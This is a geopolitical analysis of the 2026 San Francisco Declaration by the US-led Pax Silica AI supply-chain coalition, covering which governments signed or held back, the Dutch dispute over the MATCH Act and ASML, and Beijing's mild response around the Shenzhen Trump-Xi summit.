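Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. There is no sign that any of them had done so by early December. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 25 November, still referred to the United States and nine participants. That is weak evidence, because an account of the ceremony would give the same number even if others had signed since. The apparent lack of an announcement from Helberg is slightly better evidence, because he had named the four in advance and would presumably have wanted to announce their signatures.

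Euronews reported European resistance on 12 November, before the ceremony, in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The Spanish version was headlined *La UE se resiste a firmar un pacto de IA* (2026), or "The EU resists signing an AI pact". Freitas de Sousa (2026), in the Portuguese business newspaper report *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica*, lists the French and Dutch governments among the critics, who objected that the American project would take technological sovereignty away from Europe. Guancha adds that some EU members thought Washington's rules were too broad and feared losing the freedom to set their own technology policy.

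France has not joined Pax Silica. In June it called the coalition an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for the state-run Global Times, which often publicises Western quarrels, but took the French remark from Euronews.

These objections imply that at least some governments see a disadvantage in signing, even though the text has no legal force. The disadvantage the Europeans named was a loss of independence from Washington. None of these reports describes a European government holding back for fear of Chinese retaliation, although a government with that fear might well prefer to talk about sovereignty.

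### ASML and the MATCH Act

A Dutch signature would matter more than most because of ASML. The company has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also limited exports of some older models that use deep ultraviolet light. China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (2026). If the signatories turn their definition of "sensitive technologies" into joint controls, these machines will be among the first things they discuss.

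In November the Netherlands was already fighting Washington over the older machines. The MATCH Act, a bill from members of both American parties, would give allies 150 days to align their rules on selling and maintaining advanced chipmaking equipment in China with Washington's. The Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on the equipment of any ally that had not. The disputed machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that a ban would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

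The Dutch government objected to US export controls in the week when Helberg expected it to sign. On 18 November, The Next Web reported the Dutch foreign ministry's statement that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act, a US export-control bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, which cites Reuters. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) calls this one of the government's strongest warnings to Washington so far. So eleven days after the ceremony, three of the four expected signatories were working to stop the bill.

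A government can oppose the MATCH Act and still want to be in the coalition. Sjoerdsma signed the founding declaration in June on a trip he had made mainly to lobby against the bill. DutchNews explains that if the Netherlands looked like a reliable partner on technological security, Congress might accept that ASML's existing restrictions were enough. His signature was therefore a signal to American legislators rather than to China. The San Francisco text is riskier for that purpose because it calls for stronger enforcement of protective policies, which a supporter of the bill could quote against him.

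The bill also threatens Japan's toolmakers, and Japan signed, so the bill cannot fully explain the Dutch delay. The Netherlands probably also wanted to coordinate with the European Commission. Sjoerdsma said in June that the Netherlands considered it crucial to join "in good cooperation and coordination with our European partners", and the Commission signed on the same day. If the Commission was hesitating in November, the Dutch had reason to wait for it.

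### South Korea's two dependencies

South Korea, which did not sign, had more at risk in China than most of the governments that did. Industry estimates in recent years have put roughly a third or more of Samsung's flash memory production in Xi'an and a similar share of SK Hynix's working memory production in Wuxi. SK Hynix also makes flash memory in Dalian. China buys close to a fifth of South Korea's exports. Beijing could hurt these companies through inspections, lost orders or delayed mineral shipments, and Seoul remembers how South Korean businesses suffered after the missile-defence dispute.

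The same factories also need Washington's permission to bring in American equipment. At the end of 2025 the US government replaced a standing exemption for Samsung and SK Hynix with a one-year permission. Unless it changed the system during 2026, the two companies needed new approvals within weeks of the San Francisco ceremony. Helberg does not issue those approvals, but Seoul had reason to avoid disappointing any part of the American government in mid-November.

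A government in this position might be expected to sign what Washington proposes and leave criticism of China to others. South Korea's conduct in 2026 fits that description fairly well. At the June summit, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina set out Seoul's chip strategy and urged stronger global cooperation on supply chains, according to Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit*. IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026) relays the foreign ministry's account, which also described the meeting as being about cooperation in AI and semiconductors.

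On 30 October, Foreign Minister Cho Hyun met Rubio and Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, in Atlanta, where the three signed a memorandum on an Arctic and Pacific partnership. Afterwards the State Department publicly raised concerns about China's activities in the Yellow Sea, which lies between China and the Korean peninsula. *US criticism of China in Yellow Sea exposes strategic divide with Seoul* (Jung, 2026), a Korea Herald article, describes a gap between this message and Seoul's, and says Washington wanted South Korea to play a larger role in countering China. Two weeks after the Atlanta meeting, South Korea signed the declaration, but the text does not name China. In the first Korean reports of the signing, Helberg explained its importance, and no South Korean official did.

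Fear of exclusion gave South Korea another reason to stay close to Washington. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen that did not explicitly mention the Korean peninsula, and a debate followed in Seoul about whether the great powers would settle the region's security without South Korea. Jung (2026) reports in *Can Seoul avoid being sidelined in Trump's great-power diplomacy?* that South Korea wants American cooperation on North Korea's nuclear weapons, on wartime command of its own troops and on nuclear-powered submarines. Kim Sung-bae, who heads a state-affiliated security institute, was calmer and saw both opportunities and challenges for South Korea in three-way summits.

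That debate came after the signing, so it cannot prove why South Korea signed on 15 November. But Trump had already met Xi twice that year, and South Korean officials could have started worrying before a third meeting. The three requests don't concern chips, but they all depend on American goodwill, and signing a declaration that required no new law was an easy way to keep some of it.

### India, Singapore and the Emirates

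India mainly wanted American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration had placed it in the second tier of its planned licensing system for AI chips, which would have made Indian buyers depend on licences. The Trump administration abandoned the plan that May. Bhandari (2026), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the founding declaration went further and offered trusted partners the prospect of access to the "full stack" of AI technology. Bhandari also notes that India's AI programme runs on Nvidia and Google chips, and that a shortage of processing power holds back the country's developers.

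Bhandari also expects India to guard against depending too much on the United States. He argues that if India ever shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks. Cheap Chinese hardware still appeals to Indian firms. India had also been repairing relations with China since late 2024, after a deadly border clash in 2020, and in 2026 it chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. All this gave India good reason to avoid an openly anti-Chinese pact and made a text about ports, theft and resilience easier to accept.

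Singapore's government is not known to have explained its signature. China is the country's largest partner in goods trade, and Singaporean ministers have said for years that they do not want to choose between Beijing and Washington. But Singapore needed to repair its reputation on smuggling. Megaspeed is based there, and in 2025 Singaporean prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Signing a pledge against "illicit transfer" let Singapore show that it took smuggling seriously. Washington still put the country on its list of high-risk destinations the next day.

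The United Arab Emirates has committed more heavily to American chips than any other partner. In May 2025 it agreed with Washington to build a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which will need American licences for its processors. To keep getting those licences, it must persuade American officials that the chips will not reach China, the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner. Combs presented the declaration to Emirati readers as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, which is the assurance Washington has asked for. An Emirati minister could also repeat the declaration's wording in Beijing without awkwardness.

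These three governments signed partly in return for something they wanted from the United States. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that each would keep trading with China as long as Washington allowed it.

### Who else was listening

Access to technology was valuable because Washington had shown that it could withdraw it, as when it briefly curbed foreign use of two Anthropic models, a move Helberg defended in July. Membership of Pax Silica also came with some practical offers. At the June summit the State Department introduced Pax Pass, a platform to speed the movement of high-value AI products between members, and a training programme with Stanford University, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*. A government that hoped to use either had a reason to remain in good standing.

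Investors were another likely audience. Bureaucracy Times reports that Washington wants sovereign wealth funds to invest in the Pax Silica Fund, and Qatar and the Emirates own some of the largest. Israel used the occasion to promote its expertise. Israel National News reports that the Israeli delegation presented a national institute's model for putting AI to practical use, and Askal offered the coalition Israel's experience in defence and cyber security. He spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", by which he meant countries protecting their technological independence by working together. His published remarks do not mention China.

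Support for the MATCH Act in Congress had grown since the Nvidia scandal broke. Helberg could have cited the declaration as proof that allies would tighten their controls without threats. The Dutch would have welcomed that argument, but there is no record of him making it. The bill's sponsors could have replied that the Netherlands, the ally whose machines mattered most, had not signed.

The declaration offered very little to partners that feared Trump would strike a deal in Shenzhen without them. A Japanese or South Korean diplomat seeking reassurance would have wanted a promise from Trump himself, but an under secretary convened the signing. At best, partners could cite the declaration if Trump later traded away controls they cared about. If they signed for that reason, they were trying to keep US policy from changing rather than send a message to Beijing.

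### Whether Washington rallied anyone

Rallying allies means getting them to accept a risk or an expense that they would otherwise avoid. The best examples are the four partners that belong to APEC (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), which were all due in Shenzhen as China's guests three days after signing. Australia, Japan and South Korea signed even though they had been through Chinese economic pressure before, including the interruption of Japan's rare-earth supplies in 2010.

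The risk of signing was smaller than it looks. Ten governments signed together, which made it harder for Beijing to single one out, and each could truthfully say that the text named nobody. None changed a law or gave up a Chinese customer by signing. All had taken the larger political step months earlier, when they joined a coalition that newspapers were already describing as a counterweight to China. Helberg can fairly be described as having rallied partners since December 2025, but the San Francisco ceremony was closer to reassembling them.

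The Philippines has taken on a real burden by agreeing to develop a manufacturing and data hub for Pax Silica at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on a site roughly the size of 3,000 football fields. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people were protesting at the time of the signing. Farmers, students and activists say the hub could strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

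The protesters' complaints, as Maxwell relays them, are about land, power and water, and have little to do with China. But they mean the Philippine government could lose support at home by staying in the coalition. It joined in April, too late to count as a founder, so the member with the most visible domestic opposition to Pax Silica was missing from the list in San Francisco. Richer members face such opposition too. San Francisco approved a temporary halt to new data centres in October, a month before the ten governments met there to protect the infrastructure behind AI.

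## How China answered and what the Shenzhen summit produced

Beijing said very little about the declaration, and only because a reporter asked. At the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on Monday 16 November, hours after the news reached China, a Bloomberg reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between the two presidents and whether China would bring it up there.

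Mao's full answer is three sentences long in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). She said that AI belongs to all of humanity and that governments should cooperate in developing and regulating it, and she objected to dividing countries by ideology or "forming exclusive groupings". She said the two sides were "in communication" about the meeting. She did not name the United States or Pax Silica, make any demand or threat, or answer either of Bloomberg's questions.

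Most of this was stock language. Mao had already said in June that AI should not slide into an "arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). She had also said on 12 November, three days before the declaration was signed, that the two countries "maintain close communication" on meetings between their leaders, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. Her remark about communication therefore does not suggest that Beijing planned to raise the declaration with Trump.

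China was also building its own grouping. On 4 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited more countries along the Mekong to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025, and urged them to reject "bloc confrontation", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 5 November. China could thus use the phrase "exclusive groupings" to object to any American-led coalition on AI, whatever its members had signed.

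### A harsher answer to the chip rule

The next day, Beijing responded in a very different tone to the new American chip restrictions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 17 November shows that the question came from Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster friendly to Beijing. Friendly outlets often ask about subjects the ministry wants to discuss, so Guo Jiakun may have welcomed the chance to call the rule economic coercion. Nobody asked him about the declaration that day.

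The Commerce Ministry went further. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that China is "strongly dissatisfied", that the rule departs from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and that China will take countermeasures if Washington persists. The spokesperson also hoped the two countries would settle the matter by consultation, which left Beijing free to do nothing for the time being.

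In June, by comparison, the Commerce Ministry responded to an earlier American move on chips by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and urging it to correct its "wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). The ministry did not threaten countermeasures.

| Date in 2026 | American act | Who replied | Main complaint | Threat |
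|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Closing of chip "loopholes" | Commerce Ministry | Abuse of export controls | None |
| 16 November | San Francisco Declaration | Foreign Ministry | Exclusive groupings, with no country named | None |
| 17 November | Chip rule | Foreign Ministry | Economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction | To do "what is necessary" |
| 17 November | Chip rule | Commerce Ministry | Departure from the leaders' consensus | Countermeasures if Washington persists |

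Beijing's reply to the declaration was the mildest of the four, milder even than its reply to a routine tightening in June. Beijing objected most strongly when Chinese companies stood to lose something.

China did not respond angrily to every question about chips. On 18 November, the news agency AFP asked Guo about a statement by Nvidia's interim chief executive that the company was no longer shipping the H200 to China. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, Guo only referred to China's known position. Beijing may have been softening its tone the day before the talks, or it may not have minded the halt in shipments much, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

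### Xi's call for cooperation

Xi set out his own position on AI that morning in a speech to the APEC CEO Summit, hours before Trump landed. He made four proposals for the region: preserving peace, opening up trade, encouraging innovation and sharing the benefits. On innovation, he called for partnerships in science and technology and closer cooperation on AI and the digital economy. On trade, he asked governments to keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded".

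That request could be an answer to Pax Silica, but Chinese leaders have been asking for the same thing for years. The call for cooperation on AI wasn't new either. Xi had given a keynote speech in Shanghai in July on a "just and equitable" system of AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 17 July. Since he was hosting APEC in a city known for its technology companies, he would probably have raised AI in November even without the San Francisco Declaration.

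On 19 November Xi told the APEC leaders that the region should build digital infrastructure and encourage the broad use of AI. He also promised new institutions for cooperation on subjects including digital technology and cross-border data flows, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. The leaders then unanimously adopted a joint declaration. The five San Francisco signatories in APEC thus endorsed a Chinese-hosted text on innovation four days after endorsing an American one on security, and evidently did not think the American text ruled out the Chinese-hosted one.

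### How Beijing treated the partners

The summit week gave Chinese officials several chances to punish governments for signing the declaration, but Singapore fared well. Xi met Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on 20 November, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the same day that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang would visit Singapore on the 22nd and 23rd to co-chair four councils on joint projects. The ministry's transcript for that day refers to a "new stage" in relations between the two countries.

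Japan fared worse, and some observers took the pared-down welcome for Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi as a snub, though Guo said the arrangements followed international practice. But Beijing's quarrel with Tokyo was about Taiwan and wartime history, and on 12 November, before the signing, Mao had accused the Japanese government of rearming. Japan's treatment is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing viewed the declaration.

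South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, visited China on 13 and 14 November, just before his government signed. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited from 23 to 25 November, his first trip there since taking office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 23 November. Helberg had expected the Netherlands to sign about a week before that trip. Berendsen might well have preferred to wait until after it, which is a possible reason for the Dutch delay alongside the European ones, but no public evidence shows that the visit affected the decision.

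### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

Xi greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men talked for about an hour the next day, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) in Singapore's Straits Times. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem.

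In Xinhua's English version of the Chinese readout, the two sides "agreed" only to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The readout attributes everything else to one president or the other. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. He also asked for better communication on trade and warned the United States about Taiwan. Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

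Much of the public American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the talks and spoke to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports the interview. Trump also described the AI conversation to NBC.

| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump and Bessent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
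| AI safety | Xi wants coordination on risks, and human control | Both sides want "minimum guardrails" | No terms made public |
| Military AI | Nothing | Both sides agreed to keep humans involved | Missing from China's readout |
| Chips | Nothing | Controls remain; the H200 is the best chip China can buy | No announced change |
| Tariffs | Nothing | "Robust" talks on trade, without specifics | Cuts still to be completed |
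| Minerals | Nothing | Nothing specific | Left to a later Chinese decision |
| Trade truce | Nothing | No clear statement | In force until 10 January 2027; extension unsettled |
| San Francisco Declaration and Pax Silica | Nothing | Nothing in their reported remarks | No evidence that either leader raised them |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This news aggregator quotes Trump as saying that it would be good to have at least that much, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The wording is uncertain, because BigGo's other quotations from Trump that day differ from Ng's ("very unbalanced" where Ng has "very lopsided"), which suggests that somebody translated his words out of English and back. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology.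 He and Xi may have agreed that some safeguards are desirable, but nothing public shows that they agreed on any particular one.

Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but his wording changed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule, but might not break the second if commanders considered the strike minor. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with either version. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

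If Bessent is right, the understanding goes beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout does not confirm that Xi agreed to anything broader. It is unclear whether the talks counted as the exchange on AI the two governments had promised for November. Neither account mentions the incident channel agreed in September. The Chinese readout still uses "AI" where Bessent uses "SI".

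Reports also conflict on the trade truce. BigGo reported that the leaders agreed to maintain it, while Reuters reported that its fate would probably depend on their next meeting, at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. Both could be right if "maintain" meant only that each side would keep its promises until 10 January. The official documents establish only the truce's current end date.

The tariff cuts had made some progress before the summit. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, two days before the signing in San Francisco. The board was working out which goods would benefit from the planned cuts on $30 billion of trade in each direction. BigGo's figure of $60 billion is the total for both directions. The first accounts of the summit gave no date for the cuts to begin, according to the business news site China Money Network.

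A Reuters reporter says in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 6 November that China would buy more American farm goods only if both sides carried out the tariff cuts. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that he wanted him to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

Neither account mentions the declaration, but that is only weak evidence that nobody raised it. The Chinese readout also leaves out the chip rule, which two ministries had denounced two days earlier. China Money Network quotes a remark by Xi from the Chinese readout that does not appear in Xinhua's English text, so a fuller version probably exists. Still, Xi's warning on Taiwan shows that Beijing was willing to publish a complaint, and Chinese officials could have added an objection to the declaration if they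 had wanted to make it public.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the White House published their joint declaration on peace. The three presidents agreed on some points about energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### The commentaries of 24 and 25 November

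The sharpest Chinese criticism of the declaration came five days after the summit, in the English edition of Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by the science ministry. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* accuses Washington of "bloc-based maneuvering" and of turning supply chains into tools of strategic competition. It argues that excluding China would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of a large market.

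The article also quotes the Elcano Royal Institute's observation that the founding declaration had no mechanism for carrying out its principles, and calls such principles "feeble". It adds, citing the Associated Press, that American export controls had helped China's own chipmakers to grow. A short video commentary in Science and Technology Daily the next day called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of "blockading" the AI supply chain. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the article's description of the principles as feeble.

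The first commentary cites the Financial Times, which had described the pact as protecting AI supply chains from China, as evidence that the pact is directed at China. It does not cite the pact's text or any American official. The Chinese state press was therefore repeating the same reading that Korean and other reporters had taken from the Financial Times. The commentary appeared in English in a specialist newspaper, which is more useful for persuading foreign readers, perhaps including the Europeans who had yet to sign, than for warning the White House.

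### The decision on minerals

China revealed more about its intentions on 24 November, a few hours after the first commentary appeared, when its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension moved the suspension's expiry date from 27 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension also covers superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite.

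Four days earlier, China Money Network had named this deadline as a possible test of Beijing's restraint. It was a good test because the ban would have returned automatically if China had done nothing. Officials could have hurt American chip and defence companies without announcing a new measure, and explained that the suspension had expired. Instead they acted to keep the minerals available, nine days after the signing in San Francisco and eight days after the release of the chip rule.

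In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, calls the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". But a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in place, and the new suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the previous one.

The shorter period may reflect the trade truce, which the two governments had agreed in September to extend by two months, rather than a quiet reply to the declaration or the chip rule. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated story from the American broadcaster VOA, reports that analysts saw the new period as roughly matching the truce. The suspension will outlast the truce by 17 days, which gives Beijing a little time to see what happens to the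 truce before deciding on the minerals.

### Waiting for Miami

By early December, China had announced no countermeasure that was clearly a response to the chip rule, and none against the declaration. Beijing still had time to respond, since data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to obtain licences, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December. Retaliating earlier would have put that meeting at risk before the rule had done most of its damage.

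Bessent said he was approaching the Miami summit with a "very realistic point of view". Neither the start of the tariff cuts nor the future of the truce had been settled. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of the administration before Miami, because Trump was Xi's best hope of stopping further export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected relations to get harder in January, when a new Congress would take office and Democrats would press for stricter limits on chips.

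No participating government had publicly announced a first meeting of the San Francisco Declaration's five working groups. Three weeks is a short time to appoint officials from ten countries, so the delay does not show that the groups had failed. But it meant Beijing had no new decisions to respond to.

### What a mild reply can mean

Mao's three sentences fit at least three explanations. Chinese officials may have seen the declaration as a message and ignored it, because they thought it had no substance or already knew what was in it. They may have taken it seriously but put off a response for the sake of the summit. Or Washington may not have been sending Beijing a message.

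A mild reply alone does little to show whether Beijing ignored the signal, shelved its response or received no signal at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three explanations start out equally likely, and that the chance of a mild reply is 80 percent if Beijing ignored the signal, 70 percent if it shelved its response and 90 percent if there was no signal. After a mild reply, their probabilities are about 33, 29 and 38 percent, close to the initial 33 percent each.

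Two Chinese ministries attacked the chip rule two days before Trump met Xi, and on 12 November Mao had accused Washington of fabricating spy stories. Because Beijing was willing to criticise the United States that week, courtesy ahead of the summit is a less likely explanation for its mild reply to the declaration.

However, Beijing may only have been postponing its complaint about the declaration. Chinese companies stood to lose computing power under the chip rule, so the government could hardly stay silent about it, but it could safely leave a non-binding text for later. The minerals decision shows that Beijing's actions were also more restrained than its words, and if it could postpone retaliation for a binding rule, it could do the same with a complaint about a declaration. The Science and Technology Daily commentaries give this view some support, since they came out only after the summit.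 But Miami was still ahead, and a government determined to keep quiet until the talks were over would have waited longer.

The Chinese evidence therefore suggests, on balance, that Beijing was indifferent. It cannot show whether Washington meant to send a signal, because Beijing could ignore an intended signal or see one that American officials did not intend. Each explanation would need separate evidence.

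| Explanation | What would support it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing ignored a signal | American plans to send one; Chinese negotiators who never mentioned the text | Participants in the trade talks |
| Beijing understood it and waited | Private protests in November; Chinese requests to slow the working groups | Diplomats from the ten signatories |
| Washington sent no signal | Planning papers and talking points that do not treat Beijing as an audience | State Department records, staff who organised the retreat |

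Private protests are the most likely of these to become public. China has embassies in all ten countries, and many officials would see a complaint made in Seoul or Canberra. If several partners reported that Chinese diplomats had warned them about the declaration the week it was signed, Mao's mild answer would look like a decision to keep the dispute private.

A change of tone after Miami would be harder to interpret. If Beijing attacks the declaration in January, the reason might be that it no longer has a summit to protect, but the truce will also be running out then, and Congress may be pressing for new export controls. A Chinese protest about the working groups alone, when there was no active dispute over tariffs or chips, would be better evidence that the text itself had worried Beijing.
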